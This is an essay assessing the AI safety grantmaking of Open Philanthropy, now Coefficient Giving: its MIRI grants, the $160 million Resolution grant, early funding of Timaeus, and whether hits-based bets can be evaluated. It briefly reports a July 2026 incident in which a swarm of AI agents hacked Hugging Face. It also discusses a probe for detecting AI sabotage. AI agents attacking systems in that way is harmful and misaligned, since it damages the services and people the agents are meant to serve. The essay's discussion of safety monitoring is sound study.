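Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, giving so much weight to one good review was quite reasonable. Suppose 90% of reviewers would be unimpressed by unfamiliar theory that was valuable, and 98% by unfamiliar theory that wasn't. A bad review is then almost no evidence either way, while a good one multiplies the odds that the work is valuable by five. But a funder who keeps asking for reviews will eventually find an enthusiast. If 12 reviewers each have a 2% chance of loving worthless work, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them will. In this case the enthusiast was reviewing a newer result that MIRI itself thought was better, so Open Philanthropy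 wasn't simply seeking more reviews of the same work until it got a good one.

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI kept growing. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), staff saw much the same pros and cons as before but let a committee set the amount. The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the money still due from an earlier award would together cover about 60% of its budget for two years. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

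Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support over four years without ever being persuaded that the research would probably help. This is close to what Karnofsky's 2016 essay recommended, and it doesn't look like the behaviour of a funder that insists on quick, checkable results. One critic who read through four years of grants was at first reassured by how many seemed good, then noticed that nearly all those with any chance of helping with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. The MIRI grants, all made by 2020, are consistent with that complaint.

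Around 2022, MIRI shifted its main focus from technical research to warning people about the race to build superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025). This shift doesn't show that the grants were a mistake, because Open Philanthropy never thought the research had more than a modest chance of success.

### The replies, and $160 million for Resolution

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied to a writer who thought its support for technical work was surprisingly small. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the funder back too much for a year or two, and that technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But he added that when staff looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. In the October 2025 essay, the funder admitted that it had been slow to act on the growing value of technical work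 and was "playing catch-up".

A shortage of grantmakers would explain why the technical programme was small, but not why it leaned towards experiments. A shortage of excellent projects is a better explanation, though the funder may have partly caused it. If theorists believe that nobody will pay for theory, they take other jobs instead of writing proposals, and the funder finds few worth funding. The funder's 2025 call probably made this worse by setting a high bar for entirely new approaches.

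The best-funded reply came in July 2026, when Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant is slightly larger than Coefficient Giving's total spending on technical safety research in 2025. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) notes that the non-profit was only a month old. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need.

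Resolution wants to combine theory with careful experiments and to use AI for much of the work. It hopes either to make progress towards more trustworthy alignment methods or to find out why alignment is hard. Its founders argue that AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on theory. They also think theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments aimed at improving a score.

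Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes an early result of this approach. A researcher wrote a 112-page plan with the help of AI agents, then left a team of agents to translate a body of existing mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution is already using the result to extend singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible settings affects what it learns.

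Coefficient Giving's biggest bet on theory answers the charge that it won't pay for theory. But the timing partly confirms the suspicion behind that charge, because the funder made the bet just as computers began to give theorists the quick, checkable feedback it had liked in experiments. Computers can check the mathematics, but a proof can't show whether the mathematics describes a future AI system well enough to keep anyone safe.

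Some of the money also supports the kind of research that reviewers disliked in 2016. Resolution has a new team that will continue in the spirit of MIRI's Agent Foundations work. It includes Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote both papers whose importance the outside reviewers had doubted. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing the race matters more than most technical research. The 2016 advisers had said much the same about short timelines. Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away, so this part of the grant makes sense mainly as a bet that AI can greatly speed up theoretical work, or that the forecasts are wrong.

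The grant has not ended the argument about whether such work can succeed. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, before an audience of researchers. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he suspected that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, the funder's mistake was not that it gave too little money to theory.

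The $10 million for Tsimerman's institute is meant to address a different shortage, of mathematicians. It doesn't specify in advance what they will work on, so its theory of impact is fairly thin. It resembles the first grant to MATS, except that it is 40 times as large and the institute's founder already has a Fields Medal.

### Who took the early risk on Timaeus

About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, a small research group that pioneered the use of singular learning theory in AI safety and that Coefficient Giving did not discover. The others came from the UK AI Security Institute.

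Timaeus received its first funding through Manifund, a non-profit that gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to make grants on their own judgement. In August 2023, four regrantors, including Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, gave it a total of $143,000. The group later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling $1,557,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.

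Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* values donations to Timaeus as if they had been investments in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so that year's donors would have earned about 53 times their money, and Manifund's $143,000 regrant would now be worth $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting programme has cost so far, so Manifund concludes that this one regrant paid for all the others.

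The arithmetic is correct, but different assumptions could reverse the conclusion. If Resolution gets only the guaranteed $108 million, the same method gives a 36-fold return and a value of about $5.15 million, just short of the programme's cost. With the full $160 million, Timaeus has to deserve at least 14% of the credit for the regrant to cover that cost. The method also ignores the money Timaeus raised after 2023, which would have diluted the early investors in a real company.

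A deeper problem is that the 53-fold gain treats a later grant as a return. Investors who pay a high price for a start-up expect profits, and the early investors can sell their shares. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is a cost, and if Resolution achieves nothing, the early regrant will have helped steer a lot of money into a failure. The gain measures how well Manifund's regrantors spotted a team that a bigger funder would later want. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, an earlier Manifund review, claimed less and described the regrant as a signal to other funders and some money to get going.

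Timaeus's earlier funders still took the risk first, backing it when it had little to show. Open Philanthropy followed about 17 months later, when there was more evidence to judge. Open Philanthropy had taken the early risk on MATS by funding the student project. It has therefore made very early bets in AI safety, but at least one part of its largest technical grant depended on someone else making one.

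This isn't necessarily a fault. A grantmaker responsible for tens of millions of dollars a year can't spend much time on a request for $25,000, but a researcher with a small budget may already know the applicant. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Manifund is itself raising money and chose its own examples, but several are impressive. For example, it gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools for studying the inside of AI models. The arrangement works as long as small funders exist and have different tastes from the large one. Resolution plans to help by passing on a little of its own grant to outside researchers.

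### What the donors would not pay for

Another of Manifund's examples is a grant for work on AI consciousness, a subject that Open Philanthropy's main donors later avoided. In October 2023, one of Manifund's regrantors paid $7,200 so that Rob Long could spend five weeks on this work instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Longview and Macroscopic Ventures and has evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's models.

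In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, decided to stop funding a handful of small areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and, by default, not to enter new ones in the near term. Berger apologised to the grantees who lost out, and said that his organisation and Good Ventures remained deeply aligned. He said his staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds might deserve moral concern, for example, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. He also called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk.

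Habryka thought the donors were mainly avoiding work that looked strange or could hurt their reputation. He believed this kind of work had drawn many of the most talented people, and several other large donors, to AI safety. He also warned of a chilling effect, in which people stop proposing or defending anything the donors might dislike. Habryka had a stake in this because Open Philanthropy had cut funding for some of Lightcone's projects.

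Moskovitz answered that reputation was only part of the explanation, because each controversial grant also took his energy and attention, caused him stress and used up political influence. He wanted other donors to share those burdens. He worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious. He accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect but said he hadn't intended it.

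His concern can make sense even on a strict expected-value calculation. Suppose a $1 million grant to an odd subject does three times as much good per dollar as the rest of a $350 million AI portfolio. Making the grant gains the funder the equivalent of $2 million. The resulting controversy would outweigh that gain if it made the whole portfolio 1% less effective, a loss of $3.5 million, but not if it made the portfolio 0.5% less effective, a loss of $1.75 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the decision depends on how the donors feel about controversy. In 2016, Karnofsky had advised that a hits-based funder should not go out of its way to avoid controversy.

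In AI policy, the dispute was about groups on the political right. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures didn't see itself as a suitable funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, but said his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. Millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but after years of looking his team had found only a few groups that seemed good enough. The October 2025 essay adds that conservative groups benefit from identifiably conservative funders, so money from Good Ventures might have made some of them less effective.

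Habryka replied that the other donors were far too small to fill the gap, because Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this. The funder's totals suggest that other donors provided roughly 15% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, across all causes. Habryka wanted to exclude gifts that donors would have made without advice, which would lower those shares. Even at 20%, a project that Good Ventures rejects loses access to four-fifths of the money. Habryka also thought that Muehlhauser's team didn't know most of the people who could do good work on the right, partly because of choices that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. If so, the shortage of good groups has the same kind of cause as the shortage of proposals in theory.

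By 1 October 2025, Good Ventures was open to supporting research on digital minds again, and to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. The essay published the next day still listed work by some conservative groups among the examples of what might not suit Good Ventures.

Early in 2026 Moskovitz also gave MIRI $10 million, more than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. The gift doesn't specifically help theoretical work, since MIRI now focuses mainly on public warnings, but it's a strange choice for a donor who is simply afraid of controversy. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years had just raised $3.4 million towards a $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it had expected to spend much of 2026 looking for the rest. Moskovitz's gift and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor made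 that unnecessary.

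## Whether anyone can tell which bets succeeded

Defenders and critics of the AI safety grants each argue mostly from a few cases. Counting the hits across the whole portfolio would be fairer, but because hits are rare, even an accurate count is weak evidence unless the portfolio is very large.

Suppose two funders spend the same amount of money on 50 grants each. The first funder's grants turn into hits 5% of the time, and the second's 2% of the time. If all hits are the same size, the first funder does two and a half times as much good.

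| Hits in 50 grants | Funder with a 5% hit rate | Funder with a 2% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 36.4% |
| One | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Two | 26.1% | 18.6% |
| Three or more | 46.0% | 7.8% |

With a pass mark of two hits, an evaluator would misjudge the better funder 28% of the time, when it gets fewer than two, and the worse one 26% of the time, when it gets two or more. If each made 500 grants, the better funder would expect 25 hits and the worse one 10, and with a pass mark of 17 the evaluator would misjudge either of them less than 5% of the time. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, so it may soon have enough for such a test, provided that the grants' results are independent and somebody can recognise a hit.

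A single failure is even weaker evidence, because a project with a 10% chance of success fails almost as often as one with a 1% chance. But the first project is ten times as likely to succeed, so a hits-based funder learns far more from a hit than from a failure, provided it can tell that the project succeeded.

In AI safety, a hits-based funder may never be able to tell that a bet succeeded. Suppose a set of grants cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which would be an enormous achievement. If no catastrophe happens, that is only weak evidence that the grants worked, because the outcome was 91% likely with them and 90% likely without them. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence is almost as weak, and it comes too late to use, a complaint Green-Lowe made about AI governance.

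A visible result doesn't show how much credit the funder deserves. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, describes one of Open Philanthropy's clearest early successes, $3 million for campaigns against battery cages for hens. More than 200 American companies made pledges, which the government estimated would affect around 225 million hens. But Davis adds that much or all of this may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before Open Philanthropy's funding.

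### An attempt to count the hits

In 2016, Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question in his title, *How many hits does hits-based giving get*. The direct method was to wait long enough, then compare Open Philanthropy's grants with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bednets. He expected that to take years if not decades, and thought the value of reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) might never be known.

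So he turned to older foundations. Someone could take the ten biggest from 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by their total spending. If the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people, he would be pretty convinced by hits-based giving.

A volunteer took on the project in March 2017, and Wildeford and a colleague planned it in more detail. The volunteer would rank the 20 largest funders of foreign aid by how hits-based they were, then take the five largest at each end and pick four grants from each funder. Wildeford and his colleague would judge the 40 grants without knowing who had made them. They expected this to take 70 hours and raised the fee to $2,000. By August they had given up, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the rest usually had none from before 2000.

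They might not have learned much from the study anyway. If 5% of grants are hits, a random sample of 20 from the hits-based funders would include no hits 36% of the time. The plan partly allowed for this by including some grants that looked especially successful, but only from each funder's ten largest. A small early grant like the first $250,000 for MATS could not have been selected.

Nobody seems to have made the direct comparison for Open Philanthropy. The closest work in this field is a review of a much smaller funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers have since announced its end in *Closing the LTFF*. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up 23 grants worth $803,650 at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, and six had gone worse. There was very little public information about the other six, which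 accounted for 36% of the money.

Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, then thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Both reactions are reasonable, which makes it hard to judge a hits-based funder by its success rate. The ratings were also relative to expectations, so a grant could do better than expected without being a hit. One of the six grants in the top category was $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos, whose average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere was still unsure whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or some wider change.

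Sempere kept the full version private, partly because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a worthwhile risk and failed. That was considerate, but it means other funders can't learn from most of the failures.

### What the internal forecasts measure

As a partial substitute for a count of successful bets, Open Philanthropy had forecasts that its staff attached to grants and later scored. It began recording them in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*.

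*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, June 2022), the only detailed public analysis, counted 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of these true or false and 115 "not assessed", and had not yet marked the other 487.

Prieto checked calibration, meaning whether events that staff called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Staff did reasonably well, except on forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of those, so the size of the error is very uncertain. Forecasts below 10% averaged 6% and came true 12% of the time, so staff showed no sign of overrating outcomes they thought improbable. But hits-based giving often depends on much finer distinctions, such as whether events that staff call 2% likely happen 2% of the time or 1%. It would take more than a thousand such forecasts to tell.

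The other check was the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on very different questions.

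In slides for a talk the same month, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto broke the score into parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration, which is tiny. The 0.250 reflects how uncertain the events were overall, since about half of them happened. The 0.037 measures resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A perfect forecaster would have scored 0.250 on resolution, so staff achieved about 15% of the maximum. They were well calibrated but weren't very good at telling which predictions would come true.

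That result is uncomfortable for a funder whose approach depends on choosing well, but it doesn't measure how well staff choose grants. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and they may have picked questions they were especially unsure about. They also forecast only for grants they were recommending, so the scores can't show whether they were right to prefer those grants to the ones they turned down.

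The forecasts also leave out most of what a hits-based funder wants to know. About half covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Typical subjects were whether a grantee would hire staff on time, whether a trusted expert would think its work "very good", and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which depends on the funder's own opinion. Only 2% of the forecasts were worded as predictions that something bad would happen, so they are little help in judging grants that might do harm.

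Forecasting the final outcome instead would hardly help. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at old forecasts of events at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to judge even the precise ones could be hard to find.

In the talk, Prieto called the forecasts a "silver standard" for when the funder can't estimate its impact precisely, or at all. He said that accuracy didn't seem to be improving over time and that some colleagues saw little value in forecasts unconnected to decisions. He was also very worried about Goodhart's law, because the people who chose the questions also scored the answers. And an accurate forecaster can still make bad decisions, he said, because an event's likelihood is unrelated to its importance. The Brier score gives a prediction that a grantee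 will hire two people the same weight as a prediction that an AI company will adopt the grantee's safeguard.

GiveWell has trouble following up its forecasts too, although its results are much easier to measure. It made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had results when it first studied them as a group. In one forecast, staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would estimate a clean water grant to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. GiveWell (2024) reports that they hadn't made the new estimate by then because there wasn't enough new data.

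Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) doesn't seem to have published an analysis of its forecasting accuracy since 2022. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that its internal forecasting work would be "less public", with occasional insights shared. The funder closed its fund for forecasting projects on 30 March 2026, but says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

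The 2022 analysis doesn't give a separate score for AI, either. Three-quarters of the funder's areas did better than chance, but Prieto didn't say which ones. At the old rate of about one forecast per $1 million, the AI commitments planned for 2026 would produce roughly a thousand forecasts, easily enough for a separate score.

### The missing AI examples

On its current page about hits-based giving, Coefficient Giving describes three bets that paid off. It funded the protein design laboratory of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, the movement to build more housing in American cities, and the campaigns for farm animals. It also lists disappointments: research on gene drives against malaria, advocacy for pandemic preparedness, and scientific projects that stalled or made little difference. Neither list includes an AI safety grant. (Baker's laboratory uses AI, but to design proteins.)

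There are innocent reasons to leave out the AI successes. Three examples can't cover everything, and general readers easily recognise a Nobel Prize or a new housing law. The funder wasn't hiding its AI work, either. Soon after the organisation changed its name, Berger cited AI safety and MATS in the Stanford Social Innovation Review as examples of early bets with a surprisingly large return. His March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving lists AI safety among the organisation's biggest wins.

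But that win is measured differently from most of the others in the letter. According to the letter, health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives, and the farm animal work has improved the lives of more than three billion animals. In AI, the funder "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who did important work in it. The field's existence is a step towards the goal of safer AI. Berger also admits that he struggled for years to describe the organisation's record crisply.

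The absence of AI grants from the list of disappointments is harder to excuse. A funder that expects some grants to achieve nothing has surely made some of those in AI since 2015. The difficulty of observing catastrophes can't fully explain the absence, because pandemic preparedness has the same problem and is on the list. In that case, the funder could see that governments never authorised most of the proposed money. AI policy has visible failures too, such as bills that don't pass and programmes that never start.

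One fairly innocent explanation for this is that a public failure could ruin a small AI safety group, which has few other funders to turn to. Other explanations are less innocent. Smith notes that people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated target the organisation, and they would use a list of failures against it. The grant to OpenAI would be the obvious candidate for either list, and any verdict on it would restart an old argument. Coefficient Giving was also presenting itself to new donors when it published the page. Or staff may not have decided which AI grants failed, which would be the most worrying explanation for anyone hoping that the funder learns from them.

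Berger told Smith that the early AI bets had "aged really well". The article's example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. This is good evidence that the funder was right about the subject's importance, and that Redwood has skills a leading company wanted in an emergency. It doesn't show whether the rest of the portfolio was well chosen, because a funder can be early to an important problem and still back mostly useless work on it.

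In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger argued that the enormous upside of some risky grants "can more than make up for the lack of learning and adjustment over time". That can be true in expected value, but the size of the upside is an estimate, and a funder that gets no feedback won't find out if the estimate is ten times too high.

### Checking the steps instead

Open Philanthropy first expected to review each grant in depth and publish the results. By March 2018 it had dropped the plan because, as Davis explained, with so many long shots the performance of any one grant "isn't very informative". Staff would instead look for updates, which change how much they expect from a grant, and for lessons, which change how they give. Most grants would produce no lessons, since the failure of a project with a 50% chance of success is no reason to think differently about the world.

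That is right if staff know only that the project failed, but they can learn more if they know where it failed, as one of Davis's own examples shows. A programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States placed 58 people in 2016, against a goal of 150. Staff found that American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than expected and that the visa process was harder, and they didn't renew the grant. Two of the farms later secured visas for another 59 workers, so staff may have given up too soon, but they had learned which assumptions to question.

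A written theory of impact makes this kind of review possible in AI safety, where the last step usually can't be observed. The activation-monitoring team could attach a check to each step in its theory.

| Step | What someone could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects staged sabotage | Flaws caught and false alarms raised, on code the team has never seen | 9 months |
| The method works elsewhere | Another group gets similar results on a newer model | 18 months |
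| A company adopts it | Its engineers confirm that the probe runs in their own monitoring | 3 years |
| It catches real sabotage | An incident report, if the company publishes one | Unknown |
| It prevents a catastrophe | Nothing | Never |

If the first check fails, the problem is probably the method or the team. If the first two succeed and no company adopts the probe, the reason may be the false alarms or that companies don't want tools from outsiders. If the same thing happens to ten good projects, the funder should doubt an assumption behind all of them. Berger and Oehlsen write that the organisation is "testing out different theories of change" and adapting as it learns. It can do that only if somebody has written down what each theory predicts.

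Checking early steps also makes the two funders easier to tell apart. Suppose half of the better funder's grants pass their first check and a tenth of those become hits, which gives its 5% hit rate. Only a fifth of the other funder's grants pass, and a tenth of those become hits, which gives 2%. Out of 50 grants, the better funder would expect 25 to pass and the other would expect 10. Treating 17 or more passes as the sign of the better funder would misjudge either one less than 2% of the time, and the funders would know the result within a year or so.

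This works only because the two funders differ at the first step. If half of each funder's grants pass the first check, and the better funder's grants do more good only because their later steps are sounder, the early results will look the same. A grantmaker who picks competent teams with pointless plans would do very well on early checks.

Open Philanthropy's support for Metaculus, a forecasting website, is a bet whose early steps are easier to check than its later ones. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) describes a grant of $2.75 million to improve the site, produce more accurate forecasts on subjects such as AI, and so help organisations make better decisions. Anyone can score the forecasts, but the better decisions are much harder to find, and *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that there is little sign of them. The written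 theory of impact doesn't settle the dispute, but it makes clear that the two sides disagree about the step from forecasts to decisions.

Grantmakers can use a theory of impact to judge results without using it to decide who gets the money. They could approve a strange project on a hunch, then ask the researchers to spend an afternoon writing down what they expect to see first. If the researchers can't say yet, they could try again after six months of work. The funder could then compare their answers with the results.

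*AI governance work needs much better monitoring* argues that donors often monitor bednets closely and policy work hardly at all, although they know much less about what policy work achieves. It calls illegibility "a choice donors make". In AI safety, that is mostly right about the intermediate steps but unfair about the final outcome, because no donor can choose to observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

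The danger is that grantees start to aim at the steps themselves. A team that needs to show a working probe can stage sabotage that is easy to detect, and a friendly company can announce a trial that no engineer uses. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* suggests a better target. It describes the first grant to Timaeus, where success meant finding out whether a line of research was viable, so a team could succeed by reporting that its idea didn't work. But the results Richardson then cites include papers, further funding, and talks at leading AI companies, and a group could get all of these without making AI safer.

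Funders can make the same mistake. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement* reports that one of the funder's teams had become more confident in its past grants because grantees were bringing promising people into the field at a good rate. The team therefore began spending less time evaluating opportunities and more time generating new ones. That was reasonable if the new people went on to do useful work, but the team couldn't tell from their arrival whether they would.

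Coefficient Giving could reduce the temptation by separating the review from the next grant. Under the process Prieto described, grantmakers usually score their forecasts while investigating a renewal, when the grantee wants more money and the grantmaker may want to have been right. Someone else could check the steps a few months earlier, and the funder could promise not to deny a renewal solely because a team missed a step and reported it honestly.
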